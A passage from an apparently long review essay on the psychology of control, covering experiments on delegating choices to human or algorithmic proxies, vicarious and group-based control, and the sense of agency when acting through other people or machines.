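However, the correction may be too small, because participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time overall may still feel sure about a particular pair and make that choice herself. Participants also received no results during this part of the experiment, so they could not learn that their hunches were worthless. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to ask how confident people were on each trial.

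Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that participants knew they were losing money by keeping control. Their evidence is that participants accurately guessed how often they had made the right decision about delegating, which was on roughly three trials in four. But participants may have known they were wrong about a quarter of the time without knowing that nearly all their mistakes came from keeping control, so it is unclear whether they knowingly paid for it.

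These results don't refute the minimax hypothesis, though they seem to count against it. A participant who could lose £10 on a trial could lose it whether she or a fallible adviser chose. Only an adviser who was always right could improve her worst result. If she cared only about the worst possible result of each trial, she would usually have no reason to delegate, and even a slight preference for making her own choices could lead her to keep control. Miller's participants had a better reason to yield control if they thought a skilled partner could protect them from a very bad outcome.

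*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* draws on research on locus of control to predict that people should have a weaker preference for choice in an adverse or unpredictable environment. In the shapes experiment, the outcomes were random, and people held on to control just as firmly when they faced losses. But participants didn't know that the outcomes were random, and losing a few pounds in a laboratory barely counts as adversity. A better test would involve people who have learned over years that their choices make little difference.

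People also prefer to keep control when the alternative is relying on another person rather than a machine. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, in which people could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Given their own beliefs about who was more likely to be right, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time, giving up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. Because the calculation uses their own beliefs, overconfidence alone cannot explain the result.

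Bartling, Fehr and Herz, using another design, also concluded in 2014 that people value the right to decide for its own sake, not only for what it helps them get. In a related experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, one person could delegate a decision to another, who might have different interests. People delegated too little for their own financial good, often leaving both parties worse off. The researchers think this was mainly because people dislike being overruled, and the person given the decision can ignore their wishes.

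That worry is more reasonable with real proxies than with the shapes. A financial adviser may earn commission on what she sells, while a computer adviser with a known success rate has no interests of its own. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people came to enjoy choosing because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better and because they learn from the results. The experiment offered neither benefit, since a £10 win was worth the same whoever made the choice and nobody saw the results. Preferring to choose for themselves lost people money in the experiment, but it may protect them from bad proxies in other situations.

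People seem to be especially wary of bad proxies. In *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?*, participants chose whether another person or a random number generator would play a lottery for them. They were mostly indifferent between the generator and a person with attractive qualities. The researchers suggest that bad qualities were enough for people to reject a proxy, but good qualities may not have been enough for them to choose one. Participants' indifference also casts doubt on the idea that people think a lucky or capable proxy can improve their odds in a game of chance.

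### Keeping the final say

In the shapes experiment, people either made a choice or gave it up completely, but most proxies let people keep some control. A patient can refuse the operation her surgeon recommends, and an investor can tell a broker to wait. A veto like this gives people some influence over the proxy, so researchers can learn how much people value proxy control by offering them proxies with and without a veto.

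*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on whether people reject algorithms because they are machines, a tendency called algorithm aversion, or because of what they offer. In the first, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. The expert and the algorithm each either gave them the final say or invested the money automatically, and each promised a profit of either 3% or 21%. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

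In the second experiment, 210 people had a real £1 to invest. Those who had chosen a proxy that left them the final say could press a button to make or cancel the purchase. In the third, another 210 imagined using a dating service in which a person or an algorithm would choose a match for them, with 75% or 95% accuracy. The table shows how much each advantage moved people's ratings towards the proxy that offered it. Each pair gives the figure for the algorithm first, then the human.

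| Experiment | Effect of a higher profit or accuracy, in points | Effect of leaving the person the final say, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Investment of a real £1 | 2.0 and 1.9 | No reliable effect |
| Imagined dating service | 1.3 and 1.2 | 1.7 and 1.7 |

In the two investment experiments, people cared much more about profit than about having the final say. In the dating experiment, they cared somewhat more about the final say. People had no reliable preference between a human and an algorithm for investments, and only slightly preferred a human matchmaker. But when the algorithm left them the final say and the human did not, they clearly preferred the algorithm, with an average rating of 5.55.

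Schaap and Bosse conclude that the value of control depends on the kind of decision. This is plausible, because investors mostly agree that more profit is better, whereas a matchmaker can be accurate by its own standards and still choose someone the client can't stand. But the experiments offered benefits of very different sizes. A profit of 21% is seven times a profit of 3%, while 95% accuracy is only somewhat better than 75%. If the investors had been choosing between 9% and 11%, they might have cared more about having the final say. The stakes also differed, since the investors were deciding about only a pound and had little reason to care who controlled it.

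The results are consistent with the control premium. A person might pay £3 to make a £10 choice herself and still give up a veto for a sevenfold increase in profit. The results suggest that most people would give up their influence over a proxy who offers them large enough benefits.

### Having someone else check

A person who can't judge a proxy's work may want someone else to check it. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) compared this with giving people more control themselves. In the study, 181 people imagined leading a team and rated how well three applicants fitted a job. After each rating, they received a recommendation and could change their minds. One group received it from an AI system and had no further control. A second group could first set the system's priorities, such as how much weight to give work experience. A third group believed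 the recommendation came from a colleague who had used the system, and a fourth believed an experienced colleague had checked the system's recommendations.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the recommendation, which they call the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (recommendation − first rating)

For example, if someone first rates an applicant at 60, receives a recommendation of 80 and settles on 65, she has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

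The average was 0.06 in the group with the least control, 0.30 in the group that set priorities, 0.25 in the group with a colleague using the system and 0.33 in the group with a colleague checking it. Because the researchers made four comparisons, they set a stricter threshold than usual for each, a *p*-value below 0.0125. Only the difference between the group with the least control and the group with a colleague checking the system met it (*p* = 0.011). The difference between the group with the least control and the group that set priorities narrowly missed it (*p* = 0.023).

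Average scores were almost the same for people with direct control and people who had a colleague's check, and a comparison of direct control with both colleague groups together found no sign of a difference (*p* = 0.904). The results therefore don't show that a colleague's check works and direct control does not. Each group had fewer than 50 people and scores varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit of direct control. Zysk and colleagues note that earlier research by Dietvorst and others found that people judged an algorithm more favourably when they had even a little control over it.

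The colleague's check probably worked by making people more confident that the advice was good. It gave them no more control, since they could not tell the colleague what to look for or ask him to reject a recommendation. He was in effect a second proxy whom they also had to trust. Trusting him can be sensible if he knows more about hiring than they do and has no reason to approve bad advice. But if he approves whatever the system recommends, people will follow its advice more readily even though it is no better.

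Direct control in the experiment was also illusory. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, so the priorities participants set did not affect the advice they received. Participants learned this only after rating the last applicant.

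## Sharing in another's power by identifying with them

In vicarious control, a person feels stronger without trying to influence anyone, whereas the participants who set the hiring system's priorities thought they were influencing it. Rothbaum and colleagues give the example of a child who boasts that her daddy is stronger than another child's. She hasn't asked him to do anything and may never need his strength, but she is proud of it as if some of it were hers.

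A hypothetical clerk can illustrate the roughly four steps in their account. He applies for promotion year after year and never gets it. He comes to see the leader of a political movement as having the power he lacks. He then submits to the leader by adopting the leader's opinions and doing what the movement's organisers tell him. When the leader wins an election, the clerk feels that he has won too, though he still hasn't been promoted. Rothbaum and colleagues think submission is essential, because people can share in a stronger person's control only by aligning themselves with that person or becoming part of the group. They expect people to do this mostly after prolonged failure.

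If the clerk had joined to get the leader to find him a better job, he would have been attempting proxy control, and he could have judged the attempt by whether he got the job. With vicarious control, he wants the association with the leader for its own sake. He asks the leader for nothing, and he has no more actual control over the election than any other voter.

People can identify with a powerful person and also seek practical benefits from them, as a child does when she is proud of her father and asks him for toys. To find out whether vicarious control exists separately, researchers need cases in which people submit without any practical benefit. Rothbaum and colleagues looked for such cases in earlier work on identification and submission.

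### Identification

In 1958, the psychologist Herbert Kelman described people who identify with a person or group as wanting a relationship that helps define who they are, for its own sake rather than for rewards or approval. They take on the other's attitudes whether or not they value them, and they go along with the other even when nobody is watching.

In 1963, Bandura, Ross and Ross tested what makes children identify with an adult. One theory, status envy, held that children imitate a rival who enjoys the things they want. In an experiment designed to resemble a family, children could imitate either an adult who controlled rewards or an envied adult who competed with them for those rewards. They imitated the adult in control more, which suggests that power attracted them more than enjoyment did. But they may not have wanted to share that power. They might have copied the adult in the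 hope of getting rewards, or to learn how to control rewards themselves. Bandura preferred the term "imitation", and at times he suggested that people imitate others to get things.

Hetherington and Frankie's 1967 study is harder to explain that way. Children tended to copy the picture preferences of whichever parent independent observers rated as dominant, even when the researchers made it clear that the parents would never find out. The children could not have been trying to please anyone, but they may have been acting from habit. A child who has learned to avoid conflict by agreeing with her mother may keep agreeing when her mother is absent. Vicarious control also requires that the children felt more powerful afterwards, and Rothbaum and colleagues do not report this for either study.

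### Fromm's account of submission

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm gave a broader explanation of submission in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). As a child separates from its caretaker, it gains freedom but loses the strength of being attached to someone more powerful. Fromm argued that people who cannot bear the resulting loneliness and weakness try to recover that strength by giving up their independence and merging with a person, an institution, a nation or God. He saw this in the Reformation's emphasis on human insignificance, in fascism, and in the conformity of capitalist societies. He thought masochists, too, belittle themselves to escape feeling alone and powerless, rather than for the sake of suffering.

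Fromm wrote that such an escape can "alleviate the suffering for a time but it does not eliminate it". In his account, people who submit become more dependent, which makes them more afraid of being powerless, so they conform more and become more dependent still. Bandura describes a similar loop, but he attributes the continued dependence to a lack of practice rather than to fear.

Rothbaum and colleagues use Fromm's loop to argue that submissive people stay submissive because they think they would otherwise lose their share of the power. But the loop also weakens one of the researchers' main claims, that people would not persist in submission unless it gave them a sense of control. If Fromm is right, people may persist even as they feel less and less powerful.

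Fromm drew on history, politics, economics and religion, and Rothbaum and colleagues accept that his claims need more research. They think the clearest experimental support comes from studies that made people more or less aware of themselves as individuals. People who sat in front of mirrors or cameras, or heard recordings of their own voices, became more submissive. They also tried to avoid self-awareness, especially after a failure, but not when they expected to succeed by their own efforts. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that seeing themselves in a mirror reminds people that they are on their own and may fail, which makes joining something stronger more attractive.

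Other researchers made people less aware of themselves, for example by dressing them in uniforms or addressing them by a group name. In a 1979 experiment by Johnson and Downing, such participants increased the shocks they gave a stranger when they wore robes like the Ku Klux Klan's, and reduced them when they wore robes like a nurse's uniform. Rothbaum and colleagues think the participants wanted to fit in with a more powerful group and so share in its control. The participants do seem to have acted as their clothes suggested, but it is hard to see whose power they were sharing.

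Rothbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental evidence for vicarious control is "mostly indirect". They want researchers to ask people whether they feel more in control after merging into a group. They are also cautious about evidence from families, churches and political groups, whose members often say that belonging gives them strength, because such groups may simply make people more confident about acting for themselves.

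An experiment by Neufeld suggests that people may gain less sense of control from someone else's strength than from their own. Participants all tried to stay calm during a violent film by clearing their minds. Those who believed the technique was their own felt more confident than those who believed the experimenter had devised it. If relying on an expert gave people as much sense of control as relying on themselves, the two groups should have felt equally confident. However, participants had little reason to identify with the experimenter, so the experiment didn't really test vicarious control.

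### Whether it is control at all

It seems odd to say that the clerk has control, because he has not changed anything by following the leader. Yamaguchi, in Matsumoto's handbook, defines control as causing an intended event. By that definition, the leader had some control over the election, while the clerk merely wanted the same result. Defenders of vicarious control can reply that they mean perceived control, which people can have without actual control. But the clerk may not believe that he affected the election either, and may just be delighted.

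Skinner concluded in her guide that it is more useful to treat secondary control as a possible consequence of perceived control than as a part of it. On this view, the clerk first comes to believe that he can't get promoted, and following the leader is one possible response. This fits the order Rothbaum and colleagues describe. But if following the leader makes the clerk feel more capable, it also raises his perceived control. Researchers could check this by measuring how much control people feel before and after they join.

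In a 2006 review, *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*, Morling and Evered argued that researchers had interpreted secondary control so differently that it was hard to draw conclusions about it. They offered a definition meant to capture what these interpretations had in common and the spirit of the 1982 article. In this "fit-focused" model, as Parker explains in *Perceived control and treatment interventions in competitive achievement settings*, people adapt to adverse circumstances by accepting the situation and adjusting themselves. In 2007, Morling and Evered went further and titled an article "The construct formerly known as secondary control".

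Their definition helps distinguish secondary control from giving up. Parker, for instance, classes students as having relinquished control if they accept their academic situation but do little to adjust to it. By the same test, a subject who resigns himself to a king's rule has given up unless he also learns to want what the king wants.

However, the fit-focused definition seems to cover only part of vicarious control. The clerk is accepting and adjusting when he submits to the leader's authority and takes on his opinions, but not when he feels powerful on election night. Similarly, the millions of Americans who felt proud when their hockey team won Olympic gold in 1980 had nothing unpleasant to accept and no need to change. The definition therefore leaves out the feeling of shared power, which was the main reason for calling vicarious control a form of control.

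Rothbaum and colleagues considered using the word "control" "not crucial", as long as submissive people are strongly motivated to fit in. This is a reasonable defence of secondary control in general, but a weaker defence of vicarious control, because someone can badly want to fit in with a leader without feeling more powerful as a result.

It is also unclear whether people experience vicarious control as something distinct. *Construction of a Christian secondary control scale* (2025) describes a questionnaire with three items on vicarious control and three on interpretive control, which means finding a meaning in events that makes them easier to accept. The researchers designed two scales, but people's answers formed only one. But six items are not many, and Christians who draw strength from God probably also tend to see God's purpose in their troubles. Football supporters might well distinguish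 the two, since few of them look to their team to explain events such as illness.

### Regaining control through a group

The most direct later tests come from Immo Fritsche, a psychologist at Leipzig University, and his colleagues. According to their theory of group-based control, people whose personal control is threatened can recover a sense of control by thinking of themselves as "we" instead of "I". The theory applies to groups that set their own goals and act on them together, which the researchers call agentic groups.

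*Striving for group agency* (Stollberg, Fritsche and Bäcker, 2015) reports three experiments. In the first, 93 students described an important situation in their lives in which they had either no control or full control. After answering questions about their mood and sleep, they named four groups they belonged to: a task group such as a work team, an intimate group such as a family, a social category such as a nation, and a loose association such as people waiting for a bus. They then rated how much they identified with each group on a scale from 1 to 4.

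| Group | Average identification after recalling no control | Average after recalling full control |
|---|---|---|
| Task group | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Intimate group | 3.74 | 3.83 |
| Social category | 2.65 | 2.67 |
| Loose association | 1.81 | 1.66 |

Only the difference for task groups was statistically reliable. This fits the theory, because task groups exist to get things done. But the students identified with their intimate groups almost as much as the scale allowed, so the experiment could hardly have found an increase there even if people who feel helpless also turn to their families.

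Students who identified more with their task group agreed more with statements such as "Together we are strong." The researchers conclude that the threat led students to identify with the group, and that this gave them a sense of collective control. However, the students reported both in the same sitting, and they may have identified with their group because they already thought it was capable.

The other two experiments concerned groups that people might join. Among 47 participants, a threat to personal control made small groups relatively more attractive only to those who thought small groups were better at acting together. Among 78 others, who viewed pictures of groups, the threat similarly made close-knit groups more attractive depending on how agentic they seemed. The effect of the threat did not depend on participants' views of a group's power in the first of these experiments or of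 its status in the second.

This result is hard to reconcile with vicarious control. If weak people feel better by attaching themselves to the strong, a threat to their control should have made powerful and high-status groups more attractive. Stollberg and colleagues had so few participants that they could have missed an effect of power, but they did find an effect of agency in the same samples.

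Other work by Fritsche's team supports the idea that people turn to groups because they want control. The Association for Psychological Science's *'Not Me, but We'* describes a 2008 study in which reminders of death made people identify more with agentic groups, but only when the researchers presented death as uncontrollable. When people thought about deciding how they would die, for example by making a living will, the effect disappeared.

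There is less evidence that turning to a group restores control. *Control Motivation and Collective Identity*, the final report of a project funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), covers more than 20 studies. The researchers found preliminary but consistent signs that people who had turned to their group felt effective as a group. But they made less progress than planned in testing whether people regained a general sense of control, partly because they had trouble measuring the need for control directly.

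In the 2022 review *Agency Through the We*, Fritsche is more confident that identifying with agentic groups increases perceived control and well-being. Stollberg and colleagues cite research by Greenaway and others in which identifying with a group increased people's sense of control, which improved their well-being. This is close to the self-report evidence that Rothbaum and colleagues asked for.

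*Group-Based Control Restoration*, by Relke, Fritsche and Greenaway, reports two studies of people with health-threatening conditions such as chronic disease. A correlational study of 60 people and a field experiment with 212 supported their prediction that thinking about a group one belongs to would protect well-being when control was under threat. But people may feel better because a group comforts them, without feeling any more in control.

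### What is left of vicarious control

Even if groups restore a sense of control, they may not do it vicariously. A member of a work team does some of the work, so when she says "we did it", she is partly describing her own achievement. Yamaguchi would call this collective control. Taking pride in something your country or team did without your help is closer to vicarious control. Fritsche's theory covers both, since people can gain a sense of control by identifying with a group as well as by acting with it.

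Submission to a powerful person is harder to explain in this way. DFG's *Collective Spirit or False Consciousness*, a description of the team's follow-up project, states that reminders of low personal control made people more supportive of social hierarchies only when this implied that their own group could act. That suggests people accept a strong leader because he makes their group effective. But Fritsche concedes that this is often hard to distinguish from compensatory control, in which people support outside powers because they keep order. A president, for example, has power over citizens but also represents them. The follow-up project planned to test what people do when none of their groups seems able to act, which is when they would have most reason to turn to a powerful outsider.

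Until such tests give clear results, the best guess is that people do feel vicarious control, but that submitting to the powerful is not a well-established way of producing that feeling. People who have lost control seem to look for others who can act and whom they can think of as "we", and a leader's power may appeal to them mainly because it makes the group look capable.

Unlike confidence in a proxy, the clerk's feeling of power rises and falls with the leader's success rather than his own. Rothbaum and colleagues quote the anthropologist Walter Goldschmidt's remark that people find "ego gratification (or loss)" in the fortunes of their groups. If the leader wins a second election and then cuts clerks' pay, the clerk may feel more powerful while becoming poorer. By contrast, someone who had supported the leader in return for a pay rise would know that he hadn't got it.

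## Whether acting through another feels like acting

The clerk is proud of his leader's victory, but he probably doesn't think he caused it. An employee who asks her manager for a promotion and gets it has more reason to think she caused it, because she might not have been promoted without asking. But her manager argued the case and the chief executive agreed to it, so the promotion may not feel to her like something she did. Psychologists study the experience of causing an event through one's own action, which they call the "sense of agency".

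In OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard distinguishes the experience of acting from the facts about who did what, and from people's judgements about those facts. People can feel that they did something they didn't do, or do something without feeling responsible for the result.

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) separates the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is immediate, and people mostly don't notice it. Someone who flips a switch and sees the light come on doesn't have to work out who did it. The judgement comes afterwards, when she thinks about what happened and decides whether she was the cause, as she might need to if two people had reached for switches at the same moment.

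### Ratings and time estimates

Researchers measure the judgement by asking people how far they caused something or how much control they had. People may give the answer they think they ought to give. Haggard points out that the question can also seem bizarre when nobody else could have been responsible.

Most researchers measure the feeling of acting through intentional binding, the tendency for a voluntary action and its effect to seem closer together in time than they are. In experiments that Haggard and his colleagues published in 2002, people pressed a key while watching a rotating clock hand, and a tone sounded 250 milliseconds later. They reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They placed the keypress slightly later, and the tone slightly earlier, than when either occurred alone. When their movements were passive, the perceived interval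 did not shrink.

Many later experiments ask people to estimate the interval between an action and its effect. In an invented example, a tone follows a keypress by 500 milliseconds. A woman estimates the interval at 440 milliseconds when she presses the key herself and 490 when she watches someone else press it, so her estimate is 50 milliseconds shorter when she acts herself.

Researchers disagree about what this shows. *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a meta-analysis of 75 studies, supports the usual interpretation, because binding was stronger when people's actions were more voluntary. But the shift in the perceived time of the outcome also depended on how long the delay was, whether the outcome was pleasant and which sense people used to perceive it. A difference in binding may therefore have nothing to do with agency.

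Critics such as the psychologist Marc Buehner think that any cause and its effect seem closer together in time, whether or not anyone intended the effect. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment that supports this view. Volunteers either pressed a button or kept still while they saw their virtual hand press it and felt the button. The researchers found evidence that binding was the same in both cases.

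Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that predicted a later sight or sound equally well. The interval before the sight or sound seemed shorter after a movement than after an outside event, but no shorter after a voluntary movement than after a passive one. They think earlier experiments found a difference because those experiments did not rule out the other causes of this shortening, called binding, at the same time.

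If the critics are right, binding shows at most that a person connects two events, not that she feels she caused one of them. Binding also seems to be a poor measure of who feels more agency in general. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* reports no reliable relation between people's binding and their scores on an agency questionnaire. Differences in binding between situations are more convincing evidence about agency when people's ratings differ in the same way.

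### Controlling someone else's arms

People can feel some control over actions they have no part in. In *Vicarious Agency*, Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman (2004) had each participant stand in front of a mirror in a smock, with their arms hidden underneath. A helper stood behind, out of sight, and reached through the sleeves, so that the helper's arms appeared where the participant's should have been. The helper then heard 26 taped instructions, such as to wave hello with the right hand.

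Of the 33 participants, 16 heard the instructions too. They rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Hearing the instructions explained about 19% of the variance in ratings. Even the higher average was below the middle of the scale, and the instructions did not reliably make the arms look or feel more like the participants' own.

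In a second experiment, with 137 people, the average control rating was 2.46 for those who heard the right instructions, 1.74 for those who heard nothing and 1.77 for those who heard instructions that didn't match the movements. The helper also snapped a rubber band against one wrist before and after the session. Only those who had heard the right instructions showed as strong a skin response to the second snap as to the first. This suggests that they weren't simply giving the ratings they thought the researchers wanted. However, the strength of people's skin responses was unrelated to how much control they reported.

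The third experiment, with 123 people, varied when participants heard the instructions. Those who heard them three seconds before the helper did gave an average control rating of 2.55, while those who heard them three seconds after the helper gave 1.71, about the same as those who heard silence (1.82). Participants who heard them at the same time as the helper, as in the first two experiments, averaged only 2.02, so the effect of simultaneous instructions may be smaller than it first seemed. But taken together, the groups with advance or simultaneous instructions reported reliably more control than the others.

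Wegner and colleagues think people feel that they caused an action when a matching thought comes just before it and they notice no other cause. Someone who asks a proxy for something also knows beforehand what is supposed to happen. This could give her some sense of agency, even if her request makes no difference. The participants in the smocks had no influence, because the helper was following the tape.

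### Giving a signal

Pfister, Obhi and colleagues (2014), in *Action and perception in social contexts*, studied people who actually caused another person to act. The 28 participants worked in pairs and took turns as leader and follower. The leader pressed a key whenever she liked, which produced a tone, and the follower pressed another key as soon as he heard it. Leaders estimated the interval between the tone and the follower's keypress as shorter than followers did (Cohen's *d* = 0.33).

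This difference only just reached statistical significance, but a second experiment with 24 people found a larger one (*d* = 0.55). In that experiment, the follower's keypress also produced a tone. Leaders and followers hardly differed in their estimates of the interval between this keypress and its tone (*d* = 0.10), and neither seemed to perceive it as compressed. Leaders therefore seem to have felt some agency over the follower's keypress, but not over the tone it produced.

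The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks, because when Pfister and colleagues directly tested whether the gap between leaders and followers depended on the interval, the result was not quite significant (*p* = 0.094). They suggest that the last tone may have come too long after the leader's keypress, or that too much had happened in between.

The measure is also limited because the last interval began with the follower's action, whereas binding experiments usually ask people about the interval between their own action and its effect. The leaders were therefore reporting how closely connected the follower's action and the tone seemed. A leader could have felt that she caused the tone without this interval seeming any shorter.

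### Giving an order

Pfister's leaders chose only the timing of the follower's action, whereas Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, let people decide what someone else would do. They tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give the victim a painful electric shock while the commander watched. In the other, the commander told the agent whether to give the shock. Whoever made the decision earned €0.05 for each shock, and so did an agent who gave one on the commander's orders.

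Each keypress by the agent produced a tone after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, along with the shock if there was one. Commanders and agents both estimated this interval. Afterwards, they rated how responsible they had felt when they acted or gave orders.

| Role | Average estimate of the interval | Average rating of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acting freely | 437 ms | 89% |
| Agent following orders | 487 ms | 41% |
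| Commander giving orders | 477 ms | 81.5% |
| Commander only watching | 475 ms | Not reported |

People gave shorter estimates when they acted freely than when they followed orders (*d* = 0.73) or gave them (*d* = 0.39). Commanders' estimates were about the same whether they decided on the shock or watched someone else decide. Yet they rated themselves nearly as responsible when they gave orders as when they acted freely, and the difference was not statistically reliable.

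Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have reported feeling responsible because they knew they should. That is possible, but the time estimates don't prove that commanders lacked a feeling of agency. Free agents judged the interval after their own keypress, while commanders judged it after someone else's. According to a meta-analysis that Haggard cites, people show less binding for actions they observe than for their own.

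A second experiment, with 33 women, partly dealt with this. Commanders now gave orders by pressing a key, and estimated the time from that keypress to the tone. Their estimates were no more compressed when agents had to obey than when agents could refuse, or when the computer displayed a random order instead of the commander's choice. Because the interval included the agent's reaction time, the researchers could not compare commanders with people who gave the shocks themselves. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, a similar study, found no reliable difference in time estimates between people who gave orders and people who passed them on, but it had no condition in which people acted for themselves.

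Commanders felt 90% responsible when agents had to obey, 64% when the order was random and 42% when agents could refuse. These ratings were partly accurate, since commanders had the most influence when agents had to obey. But they felt more responsible when orders were random, and their choices made no difference, than when agents could refuse, even though those agents refused only about 32% of the time. If those agents disobeyed orders to shock and orders not to shock equally often, ordering a shock raised its probability from 0.32 to 0.68 (ΔP = 0.36).

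Participants may have held the agent responsible when she was free to choose, but had nobody else to hold responsible when the order was random. They also earned money from the shocks only when agents had to follow the order on the screen. Under either explanation, people seem to consider more than the difference their request made when they judge how much they caused.

Giving orders might make people more willing to cause harm if it makes them feel less agency, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the first experiment, people ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 out of 60, against 29.2), but in the second they ordered fewer (31.3 against 36.3). Caspar and colleagues think that agents in the second experiment may have given more shocks because the victim could not tell whether they or the commander had made the decision.

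### Handing the work to a machine

Researchers can vary how much a person does by having a machine take over part of a task. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft and steer it away from other aircraft. With the least automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. As automation increased, the autopilot took over choosing the heading, then setting it, and finally carrying it out, so that participants only watched.

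With each increase in automation, participants estimated a longer interval between the command and the message reporting its result. They also gave lower ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. Both effects were large (partial η² = 0.69 for the estimates and 0.79 for the ratings).

In three of the four conditions, participants carried out the command by pressing the same button. If binding depended only on whether the keypress caused the result, it should have been about equally strong in all three. Deciding what to do therefore seems to matter too, though participants may also have paid more attention when they had more to do. Berberian and colleagues found that each person's estimates and ratings were closely related (an average correlation of −0.84), but each correlation was based on only four conditions, and two measures that both change steadily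 with automation will almost inevitably be correlated.

People's sense of agency may depend more on who controls a machine than on how much it does by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and rate, on five-point scales, how much agency they would have. The first robot was fully autonomous, the second learned tasks from the user's demonstrations, a professional remotely operated the third, and the user remotely operated the fourth.

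In the researchers' statistical model, involving a third party lowered ratings by about 2.0 points, as when a professional rather than the user operated the robot. Having the robot act autonomously lowered them by about 0.9 points, as when the user had taught it. The researchers counted the fully autonomous robot as involving a third party too, because its manufacturer had written the program. Its ratings were about 1.9 points lower than those of the user-operated robot, which is less than the sum of the two effects.

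This suggests that people can let a machine act for them and still expect to feel in control, as long as it does what they taught it to do. But the robots also differed in other ways, since users could take over from the robot they had taught if they didn't like what it was doing, while the fully autonomous one could start tasks that nobody had asked for. Participants were also rating descriptions of robots, and may feel differently about one that has been cleaning their kitchen for a month.

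### Asking a computer to act

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle adapted Pfister's design to a computer that follows instructions. In their first online study, 36 people pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. Participants chose the direction with an arrow key in one condition, while in the other they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

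Participants underestimated the interval between their keypress and the beep, and overestimated the one between the voice and the movement. Their average error for the interval between the beep and the voice was close to zero. Whether they had chosen the direction made no reliable difference. But they had little reason to care where the square went, and the beep made the voice seem less like a response to them.

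The second study, with 50 people, removed the beep and turned the task into a game in which a ghost moved left or right, gaining or losing points. When participants could choose the direction, they chose the one that gained points 99% of the time. As before, the researchers found binding between the keypress and the voice, but not between the voice and the ghost's movement. Choosing the direction made no reliable difference to either.

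Participants also rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement, from 0 to 4. Ratings were mostly high when they had chosen the direction and mostly low when the computer had chosen it. With a random direction, ratings were low even when the ghost won points, so people weren't just taking credit for good results. Didion and colleagues conclude that people have no immediate feeling of agency over what a computer does on their instructions, but judge that they caused it if the outcome is meaningful and their instruction is specific.

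The researchers only partly tested the second half of that conclusion. They compared specific instructions with general ones, but they asked for ratings only in the game, so they can't show that a meaningful outcome is necessary. People might have given equally high ratings for moving the square.

The first half is also uncertain. Like Pfister's leaders, participants estimated a final interval that did not begin with their own action. The researchers also used a regression to adjust the errors for interval length, which sets the average error close to zero. So if participants compressed the first interval more than average, the later ones had to come out above average. The adjusted errors show that binding was weaker for the movement than for the computer's reply, but not that it was absent. Didion and colleagues do report a similar pattern in the unadjusted errors from the first study.

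It is also unclear whether acting through a machine feels different from acting through a person. Obhi and Hall found that people who pressed a key together with another person showed binding even when the other person started the press, but did not find this when the partner was a computer. However, *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports no overall difference in binding between people acting alone, with a person and with a computer.

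### When people conclude that they caused it

The sense of agency that people gain through a proxy therefore seems to be mainly a judgement. Caspar's commanders and the players who chose the ghost's direction readily said they were responsible, but neither group showed much sign of an immediate feeling of agency. If binding does not measure that feeling, the feeling may be stronger than these experiments suggest, but the ratings would still show what people conclude when asked.

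To reach such a conclusion, people need to know what they asked for. In the game, the ghost never moved until the participant pressed a key, so in one sense she caused every movement. But people gave themselves little credit for a movement when they hadn't chosen its direction. Similarly, an employee who asks her manager for a transfer to the Leeds office and gets it can easily recognize the result as what she wanted. If she had asked for "something better" and received a different job title, she might wonder whether the manager had planned it anyway.

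People probably also need to see the result. None of these experiments tested this directly, because none hid the result. But Wegner's participants gained no extra sense of control from instructions that didn't match the helper's movements, and someone who can't see what her proxy did can't check whether it matches her request. If the employee's manager argues for her at a meeting and she never hears about it, she may feel that she has done nothing, even though he spoke because she asked.

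The judgement can also be wrong when the request is specific and the result is plain, for example if the manager had already arranged the transfer to Leeds. Didion and colleagues recommend that designers make people pause and reflect on their instructions to computers, so that people take responsibility for the results. This might help those who are in control, but it could also persuade people that they caused something that would have happened anyway.

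## Relying on doctors

A woman with breast cancer can't remove her own tumour, so she needs a proxy, usually a doctor. Serious illness is a good test of when relying on a proxy helps, because researchers can compare patients whose doctors can do a great deal with patients whose doctors can do little. However, most studies measure how well patients cope psychologically, not whether they recover.

### What the questionnaires measure

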